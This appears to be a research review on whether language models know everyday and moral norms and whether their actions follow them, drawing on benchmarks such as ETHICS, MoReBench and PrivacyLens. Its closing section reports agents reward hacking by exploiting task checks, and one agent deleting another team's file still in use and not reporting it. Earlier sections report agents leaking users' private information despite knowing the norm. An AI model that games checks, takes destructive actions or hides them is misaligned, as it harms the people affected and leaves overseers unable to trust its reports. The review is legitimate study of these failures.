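If a base model's probabilities for actions are a poor guide to what it knows about norms, researchers can compare its probabilities for verdicts instead. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei did this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), without giving the models any human verdicts to copy. They used internal coherence maximisation, an algorithm from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025).

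The algorithm takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. If D is the set of labelled claims, with x_i a claim and y_i its label, the algorithm tries to maximise

U(D) = α × Σ log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Suppose the labels mark theft, fraud and littering as wrong and sharing lunch as fine. A model that represents wrongness can use these labels to predict the one for vandalism, but random labels wouldn't help it. I(D) counts contradictions, and penalizing them discourages trivial solutions, such as labelling everything "true". α sets the balance between the sum and this penalty.

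The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps each change that improves the score, and sometimes one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

Alizadeh and colleagues applied this to four base models and 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements that draws partly on Moral Stories. For every model, the labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model did only slightly better than chance. Post-trained chat models with ordinary prompts did better than base models prompted the same way, but worse than the search.

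The team also tested the search on everyday moral cases from the ETHICS benchmark, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog. The search raised the accuracy of a later version of the Mistral-7B base model from 67% to 96%. Leteno and colleagues had found that the original base version gave moral actions no higher probability than immoral ones. The two tests used different cases, but together they suggest that a base model can contain much knowledge of norms that its probabilities for actions don't reflect.

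Results were much weaker on the benchmark's utilitarian questions, where the same Mistral model went from 49% to 60%. These questions ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, so the low score is little evidence of how well the model understands norms, though Alizadeh and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of weighing consequences.

A third test used statements about whether particular groups have particular human rights. The search reduced the average error rate from about 12% for base models with ordinary prompts to 4%. All the models made fewer errors when a statement said that a group "should have" a right than when it said that the group has it. The researchers take this as a sign that models have learned people's aspirations against bias. Some of the remaining errors may be accurate descriptions, though, since an output denying that poor people have a certain right could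 match how some country treats them.

### What the search for coherent labels can miss

The algorithm can only find distinctions that a model already represents prominently. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. When they asked which of two poems was better without explaining the preference, the algorithm's labels were no more accurate than guesses. Its success on moral claims therefore suggests that the distinction between right and wrong is prominent in these base models. But the models may have learned this distinction without understanding norms, for example by learning which acts people describe in disapproving words.

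The benchmarks also favour clear cases. ETHICS excludes items on which annotators disagreed, and its annotators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. High accuracy on such items shows that a model can recover a consensus among English speakers, but it is weak evidence of how the model would judge disputed cases or norms from elsewhere. Both benchmarks had also been public for years, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers.

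Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another distinction is more prominent than the one the researchers want. They gave a base model political statements and asked whether each was factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The team tested a method related to Wen's algorithm that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate, but they did not test Wen's algorithm itself.

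They also mixed solutions to maths problems with statements of political values, such as liberal and conservative claims about what society ought to do. A good method would give the maths solutions confident scores and the political statements scores near the middle, but the methods scored both with about the same confidence. Labels drawn from a base model could therefore reflect one side's politics on a disputed norm and appear as certain as labels for maths solutions.

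## Do more capable models know norms better when asked?

More capable models tend to know norms better when asked about clear, familiar cases. The link is much weaker for hard dilemmas, and leading models from early 2026 were poor at describing how norms differ between countries.

### Everyday norms in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The survey also had 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for each scenario to two decimal places. They repeated this five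 times and averaged the answers.

They scored the model by

mean absolute error = (1/S) × Σ |estimate for scenario s − average human rating for scenario s|

where S is the number of scenarios. They scored each participant in the same way, using the person's own rating as the estimate. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant was off by more. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it still beat 553 of the 555. Three other models did almost as well.

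| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 was newer and more capable than GPT-4.5 but had a larger error. However, its estimates followed the human averages slightly more closely, accounting for 91% of the variation between scenarios compared with 89% for GPT-4.5. A model can rank scenarios almost correctly and still have a large error, for example by rating all of them too low. Whether GPT-5 knew these norms better therefore depends on the measure, and the difference is small on both measures.

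In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but a lower general ability score. One model is far too little evidence to conclude that knowledge of everyday norms follows loss more closely than it follows general ability.

### Why predicting an average favours the model

Participants gave their own opinions, while the model tried to guess the average, which alone gives the model a large advantage. Suppose five people rate singing in a park at 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8. The average is 6, and their ratings differ from it by a mean of 1.6 points, even if all five know what the others think. A model that guesses 5.5 is off by only 0.5 and beats four of the five. The advantage is greater over 50 scenarios, because somebody will be close to the average on any one of them but hardly anybody will be close on all of them.

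Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ. They defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, so each person's rating is in effect an estimate of that standard. This is plausible for belching in church but less so for flirting in a bar, where people may have different standards.

In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) thought the test was rigged in favour of humans, because the right answers are whatever humans typically say. That would help humans as a group, but each participant competed alone, and the model is more like the group than any one participant is, because it learned from text written by so many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites a description of language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing"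 for this reason.

Asking people to estimate the average too makes the comparison fairer. The same team did this with 320 people and six models in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026). The models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme ratings, as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though the researchers asked for a population average.

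Models also compare well with individual people at spotting moral content in a text. According to Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, models ranked on average in the top quarter of human annotators. The average annotator missed the moral content in more than half of the texts that had any.

### The errors that models share

In the study with 320 people, each person made different mistakes, so averaging their estimates largely cancelled the mistakes out and made the result much more accurate. The models made similar mistakes to one another, so averaging their estimates helped little. Combining people's estimates with the models' estimates gave the most accurate results.

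For example, participants in the earlier study rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and the estimates from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants had hymns and prayers in mind, while the models' estimates fit somebody reading privately during the service. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high, perhaps because films and novels contain so much of it. They also rated mumbling there too low, although it is the considerate way to talk during a film.

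The errors of different models were correlated, with pairwise correlations of 0.29 to 0.60, averaging about 0.5. Some of this correlation comes from noise in the human averages, since the researchers compared every model with the same averages. But the typical standard error of those averages was only 0.32 points, too small to produce a correlation much above 0.2.

The correlation limits what averaging can do. If k estimators make errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

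error of the average = error of one estimator × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between models' errors, averaging four models reduces the error by 21%, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than 29%. If people's errors were uncorrelated, averaging 100 people would reduce the error by 90%. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports a similar problem with social biases, which averaging several models' responses to news headlines can make worse. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a norm.

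An average also hides how much people disagree. Nguyen and colleagues had found that a model's probability of answering "yes" was a poor guide to the share of people who would. A common method is to ask a model the same question many times and treat the spread of its answers as the spread of human opinion. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, recovered the range of human answers better by asking models for the standard deviation or the share of people who would choose each answer. They used 144 moral scenarios rated by 727 Americans, and 38 questions about family values from surveys in 32 countries. The models predicted human disagreement fairly well but predicted their own errors poorly. A single way of asking may therefore understate how well a model understands a norm.

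### Moral judgement, conduct and general ability

Seeing how norm knowledge changes with ability requires comparing many models of very different strengths, not just a few leading ones. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares dozens of such models. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety, and the paper examines which safety benchmarks make this possible.

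They began with results on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then gave each model a general ability score,

ability score of model i = Σ w_j × z_ij

where z_ij is the model's rescaled result on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, subject to their squares adding up to 1. Among 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results. Finally, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by ability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning better behaviour.

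Their section on machine ethics covers three benchmarks. ETHICS, which Alizadeh and colleagues also used, tests models' judgements about everyday moral cases. MACHIAVELLI scores models' choices in text-based adventure games for harm and power-seeking. The third measures sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer a user prefers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
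|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgements | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Choices in games | −0.499 | −0.316 |
| Sycophancy | Replies to users | −0.668 | −0.668 |

If the ability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the capability benchmarks, a typical benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. ETHICS therefore tracked general ability about as closely as the mathematics and medicine tests did. A developer could have raised a model's ETHICS score just by making the model bigger.

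On MACHIAVELLI, more capable models tended to make worse choices, perhaps partly because they are better at pursuing a game's goals. The differences between models were small.

Ren and colleagues gave both tests to the same models, so the two correlations also limit how well ETHICS could have predicted conduct in the games. If two tests have correlations of a and b with ability, the correlation between the tests must lie in the range

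ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.822 and b = −0.499, the range is −0.90 to 0.08. Among these models, better moral judgement either went with worse conduct in the games or was almost unrelated to it.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure general ability, while tests of behaviour may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how each benchmark correlates with general ability.

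The figures are now dated, since the models included Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x22B. Newer work has focused on how models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared agents' safety with their models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two responses. The correlation was about 0.10, so more capable models behaved little better than less capable ones.

Negative correlations can also disappear when researchers add models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are safe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. The two benchmarks seemed to rank a small set of models in opposite orders, but this pattern did not hold in a set of 18. Across the agent-safety benchmarks in the study, the median correlation between two benchmarks was only 0.22. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026)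 compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability ranked models consistently, but tests of the same safety concept did not. A single score for "ethics" or "safety" may therefore combine several things that don't improve together.

### Dilemmas without a single right answer

ETHICS leaves out disputed cases, but *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

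The researchers graded the reasoning instead of the verdict. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then decided which criteria a response met. The main results are for the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

Scores had little relationship with general ability. Their correlations with benchmarks of user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and coding ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families that came in several sizes.

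The two studies compared very different sets of models, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for ETHICS. Ren and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, and this wider range of ability makes a correlation easier to detect. Chiu and colleagues reported results for 14 recent reasoning models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

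Length also affected the scores, because smaller models tended to write out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The uncorrected scores partly measure how much a model writes, which is a poor guide to how well it understands the dilemma.

The models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another logically. It isn't clear how bad 48% is, because a good answer can miss many of the criteria. The researchers had experts write high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas, arguing for one conclusion and then for the other, and these answers scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, out of a possible 1. The similarity of the two scores suggests that the criteria don't favour either conclusion.

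### How far the criteria were to blame

Zhu and Lazar argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026) that *MoReBench* had made models look worse than they are. They gave models the same task as the experts, which was to write a list of criteria for judging answers to a dilemma. Then they measured how much of the experts' list each model's list covered, and compared this with the score for the model's ordinary answer.

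| Model | Experts' criteria covered by its list | Score for its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The small models listed nearly as many of the relevant considerations as the large ones, but used fewer of them in their answers. This is consistent with the distinction between knowing a norm and applying it to a case. It may also mean that the coverage test is lenient, since a long list of general considerations could match many of the experts' points without showing much understanding of the dilemma.

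Zhu and Lazar also examined how the experts had worded their criteria. *MoReBench* had asked the experts for criteria that each covered one point and that most good answers would meet, but many criteria required a particular line of argument or combined several points. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites for those that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they altered 5,043 of the 11,450 public criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

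The size of this rise is weak evidence, because more general criteria are easier to meet and the two models that revised the criteria were among the 13 tested. A comparison of matched criteria is more convincing. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which an expert and a model made the same or nearly the same point, and scored the same response against both versions. Responses met 81.4% of the experts' versions and 89.4% of the models' versions. The gap was still 4 points among the pairs with the most similar wording. So the wording of the criteria did lower scores, though probably by less than 18 points.

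The revised test still shows little advantage for larger models. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Nearly every model scores about 90, so the test does little to show which one understands norms best. Zhu and Lazar add that their method doesn't test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the considerations behind it, which is a large part of judging a case well.

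### Differences between countries

Models that predict American norms well are much worse at predicting how norms vary around the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with the survey of 90 societies from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. For each society, the models estimated the average ratings of 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

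The estimates can be wrong about the size of the differences or about their pattern. Suppose people in three countries rate kissing on a bus at −1, 0 and 1. Estimates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would have the right pattern but half the spread, while estimates of 1, 0 and −1 would have the right spread but put the countries in reverse order.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the spread in the survey | Average correlation with the survey's pattern | Average error within a society (points) |
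|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

All four models greatly underestimated how much societies differ and were poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. GPT-5.4 is about seven months newer than GPT-5 but did slightly worse on every measure. The comparison is imperfect because the models' reasoning settings differed, but it gives no sign that knowledge of other countries' norms improves automatically with general ability.

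The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, their accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people chose vulgarity as the main objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. If so, the poor results for ordinary behaviour are another effect of how seldom people write about well-established conventions.

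Errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Most of this relationship disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios, so it is weaker evidence of a Western bias than it first appears. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes another study, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures.

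When the researchers named no society, the estimates most closely matched the models' own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four. In the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match. The estimates were less similar to Americans' actual answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in similarity among the 90 societies surveyed. So by default, the models gave something like their own picture of American norms, which isn't always accurate.

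The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its participants weren't nationally representative and about 70% were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its average correlation with students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack knowledge of particular societies or have knowledge that the prompts didn't bring out.

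### Asking in the local language

The main tests used English prompts, although participants had answered in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. The average correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' answers differed more between societies. Every model still underestimated how much societies differ, but using the translations reduced this shortfall by 22% to 69%, depending on the model.

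A larger spread is only an improvement if the added differences are real. To check this, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. In two models, the extra variation matched the survey better than the variation from English prompts did. In the other two it didn't, so prompting in another language sometimes made a model exaggerate the wrong differences.

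Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia provides the cleanest test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Their ratings differed, but none of the four models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

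## Do models follow the norms they can state?

Models often break norms that they can state correctly. To show this, researchers have to question a model about a norm and then watch the same model act where the norm applies. The MACHIAVELLI games provided early, tentative evidence, because models with better moral judgement didn't behave better in them. However, the questions used to test their judgement covered different situations from the games.

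### A job search and an email to the boss

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison for privacy norms. In one case, John is talking to a few companies about changing jobs, and he asks an AI agent to help with an email to his manager. The agent can read his calendar, which includes a lunch with a recruiter. John hasn't told the agent to keep quiet about the lunch, but most people would expect it to.

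Shao and colleagues describe each case by the kind of information, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and how it travels. Changing any one of these can change whether sharing the information is acceptable. If the agent had learned of John's job search from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended, mentioning it would be fine.

The researchers built and ran the test in four steps:

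1. They collected 493 cases from US privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and a survey of the public. They kept a case only if at least two of three annotators considered it sensitive.
2. GPT-4 expanded each case into a short story, leaving out words such as "private" and "confidential" that would give the norm away.
3. An agent running on GPT-4 carried out the user's request with simulated email, calendar and notes. The researchers saved the record of its work up to the final action, such as sending the email.
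4. They gave the record to nine models. Each model answered a question about whether it was acceptable to share the information, and separately wrote the final action.

Another language model then checked whether a reader could infer the private information from the final action. The table gives results for five of the nine models, all of which had instructions to protect privacy.

| Model | Correct answers | Actions that leaked | Helpful actions that leaked |
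|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.0% | 24.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 39.1% | 38.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 20.5% | 23.2% |

The last column leaves out actions that failed to do what the user asked, since an agent that sends a useless email may protect privacy by accident. GPT-4's exact figure in that column was 25.68%.

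These percentages imply that GPT-4 answered 5 of the 493 questions wrongly and leaked information in 121 cases. In at least 116 of those cases, it had correctly answered that sharing the information was unacceptable. Claude 3 Sonnet answered every question correctly but leaked information in 184 cases.

Models that answered more questions correctly didn't leak less either. If anything, they leaked slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 across the nine models between correct answers and leaks among helpful actions. Nine models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but this result makes a large benefit from knowledge unlikely.

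Telling the models to protect privacy made little difference. GPT-4's leak rate fell from 26.4% to 24.5% of all actions, and Llama 3 70B's rose. This is partly because protecting privacy can conflict with doing the job. In one case GPT-4 disclosed somebody's school grades and received the top score for helpfulness, while in another it withheld private information and scored 1 out of 3. Llama 3 8B's low leak rate is less impressive than it looks, because its actions included inviting the recipient to look at the user's notes.

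The right answer to every question on the test was "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The privacy instructions raised ChatGPT-3.5's score from 64% to 91%, which may only mean that it objected more often. Including acceptable cases, such as the one with the meeting transcript, would have shown whether the models could tell acceptable cases from unacceptable ones.

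The other weakness is the automatic check, which agreed with a majority of human annotators on 92% of 153 judgements. It recorded a leak if a reader could infer any one of the sensitive facts, so a single false alarm was enough to misclassify a harmless email. With three facts in a case and a false alarm on 4% of facts, it would wrongly record a leak in about 11% of harmless emails. It may also have missed real leaks. The true leak rates could therefore differ from the published ones by several percentage points, but errors of this size wouldn't bring GPT-4's leak rate close to its 1% rate of wrong answers.

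Testing each norm only once can also make an agent look safer than it is. Shao and colleagues took ten of the norms and wrote five new versions of each case, for example by giving the recipient a legitimate reason to ask. ChatGPT-3.5 leaked in two of the ten original cases, but it leaked in at least one new version for five of the ten norms.

### Declared values and everyday choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in ten newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and in 47 people from the United States. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, such as security, tradition, achievement and benevolence.

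The models and the people first completed a standard questionnaire, rating how closely they resembled short portraits of people with different values. They then answered questions from ValAct-15K, a collection of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each question offers four actions, each expressing a different value. Each value was scored by how strongly a model or person declared it and by how often they chose the action that expressed it. Across the ten values, the two scores correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

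The researchers call this a "knowledge-action gap", but neither half of the name fits well. The questionnaire measures what people value, not whether they know a norm. A person who cares little for tradition may still know how to behave at a funeral. And the "actions" are answers to multiple-choice questions, so the researchers are comparing two kinds of answers.

A low correlation isn't necessarily a failing, since someone who values adventure can sensibly choose a safe pension. The figure for models is imprecise because it rests on only ten values, and the ten models chose so similarly (every pair had a correlation of at least 0.99) that they hardly count as ten independent tests. Inconsistency probably lowered the correlation for people, who gave the same answer only 69% of the time when asked a question again with the options in a different order.

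The models' average choices had a correlation of 0.99 with people's, and their average questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.91. So the gap between what the models declared and what they chose was much like the gap in people. A model might learn this gap from human writing, which contains both people's stated principles and accounts of what they then did, but the study didn't test where the gap came from.

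A second experiment comes closer to comparing knowledge with conduct. Four of the models were right 88.7% of the time on average when asked to pick the action that best expressed a given value. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 points on average and 6.6 points for achievement. Some of these errors may have been accurate portrayals, since even a very ambitious person doesn't always choose the ambitious option.

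### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

People sometimes follow their values more closely when they stop to think. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether the same is true of models, using written advice instead of multiple-choice answers. For each dilemma, a model first marked each of Schwartz's ten values as one that advice to the user should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. It then wrote the advice immediately in one run and after writing four steps of reasoning in another. Two other language models judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

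To measure the match, the researchers calculated a score for each of the three labels,

F1 = 2 × (times the label matches) / (times the model stated it + times the judges found it in the advice)

and averaged the three. A perfect match gives 1. The table shows the scores on the same 500 dilemmas.

| Model | Advice immediately | Reasoning first | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
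| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning before answering made the match between advice and stated values worse in three models and better in one. All four changes were statistically significant but small. On the full set of 4,941 dilemmas, reasoning moved GPT-4o's advice further from its stated values by about one step on one value in every five dilemmas, where moving from "encourage" to "neutral" counts as one step.

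Rakshit and colleagues use "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring a model's actions into line with its values. Values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice, while security was more likely to carry over. The researchers suggest that post-training may favour advice that sounds safe and socially acceptable.

But dropping a value after considering it can also be good judgement. Someone advising a student on whether to report a friend for cheating might consider the effect on the student's career and rightly decide not to mention it. The score treats a value missing from the advice as neutral, so short advice about the one thing that matters will match poorly with a statement that encouraged five values. The absolute scores probably exaggerate the gap for this reason.

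Revising the finished advice improved the match more than revising the reasoning did. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that developers should check a model's final output as well as its reasoning. That is sensible, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed the improvement, because the system that revised the advice relied on the same judges that scored the results.

These results don't show that reasoning generally makes models worse at following their values. The only model that improved was the newest of the four, and the researchers used a prompt to impose the four steps, which differs from the reasoning many current models learn in training.

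### Not knowing, not caring and not acting on what is known

An agent might tell the manager about John's job search for any of three reasons. It might not realise that the manager doesn't know. It might realise this but care more about writing a full and friendly email than about John's privacy. Or it might realise this, care more about John's privacy, and mention the search anyway. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these explanations, although it studies an agent moving around a grid rather than norms.

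Their agent used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated its beliefs about its position, the key and the door from the model's internal activity. They estimated how much it valued each situation from the moves it chose. They then defined three quantities:

- **Expected regret** is the average value the agent could get by knowing its true situation and choosing the best action, minus the expected value of the action it took.
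- **The belief–action gap** is the expected value of the best action given its beliefs, minus the expected value of the action it took.
- **The value of perfect information** is how much the agent could gain, on average, by learning its true situation before choosing.

The first is always the sum of the other two:

expected regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

For example, suppose John's agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager doesn't know about the job search, and values the outcomes like this:

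| Action | Manager doesn't know (80%) | Manager already knows (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Mention it | 0 | 10 | 2 |

If the agent mentions the job search, its expected regret is 8, because it would get 10 every time if it knew the truth, and mentioning the search is worth only 2. The belief–action gap accounts for 7 of this, because leaving the search out was worth 9. The other 1 comes from not knowing what the manager knew.

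An agent that doesn't care about privacy might value mentioning the job search at 10 in both columns of the table. Its regret would then be zero, even though it broke the same norm. So this method finds agents that act against their own values, but finding agents with bad values requires a separate comparison with human standards.

Okcu and colleagues calculated the three quantities for 3,194 moves. For the figures before reasoning, they made the model choose a move immediately.

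| Average per move | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Before reasoning, the belief–action gap made up about two thirds of the regret, so more of the regret came from failing to use information than from lacking it. Reasoning reduced the gap by about 43%. The results were similar for the 2,465 moves where the estimates of the agent's beliefs were all correct.

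Reasoning therefore helped here, but it made three of the four models that Rakshit and colleagues tested less consistent. One likely reason is that a grid has a best move that careful reasoning can find, while a dilemma requires a model to trade off several values and has no agreed answer.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. In situations kept back for testing, the values estimated before reasoning predicted only 29% of the agent's moves, and those estimated after reasoning predicted 45%. Guessing among four directions would give 25%. The researchers estimated the two sets of values separately, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

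Three of the agent's failures gave more direct evidence. When asked separately, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way, but when acting as the agent, it moved into the wall. Different values would not explain this, since hitting a wall achieves nothing.

Okcu and colleagues could tell from the model's internal activity whether the agent held the key, but editing that activity gave them little control over the agent's moves. If norms work the same way, finding a norm represented inside a model is weak evidence that it affects what the model does. Replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from another decision changed the moves much more than editing the internal activity did. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, usually well before the choice appeared in the text, so some of the later reasoning may justify a decision the model had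 already reached.

### How often agents cheat

Agents built on current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by exploiting how the task is checked or by doing something forbidden. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with those in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

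| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each model has about 125 runs, with five repeats of each scenario, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate amounts to roughly one run with cheating. The order of the best models is uncertain. For instance, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

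Differences in knowledge probably can't explain it either. If agents cheated only when they lacked knowledge of the norm, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to lack it in more than 60% of runs. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. It is hard to believe that a 2026 model can't recognize this as wrong. Even Mistral 7B, a far weaker model, answered 94% of Shao and colleagues' shortest privacy questions correctly. But Gray Swan's rates measure only conduct, so proving the point would require asking the same models about the same scenarios. An agent could also recognize the norm and still fail to check whether anyone was using the file.

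General ability is a more plausible explanation for part of the difference. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the top seven places. An agent that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat, and a more capable agent may also be better at recognising a test. The ranking changes for other kinds of conduct. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant on a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

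Comparing a model with itself is the best way to rule out differences in knowledge. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents using six leading models. Agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had previously seen an empty record.

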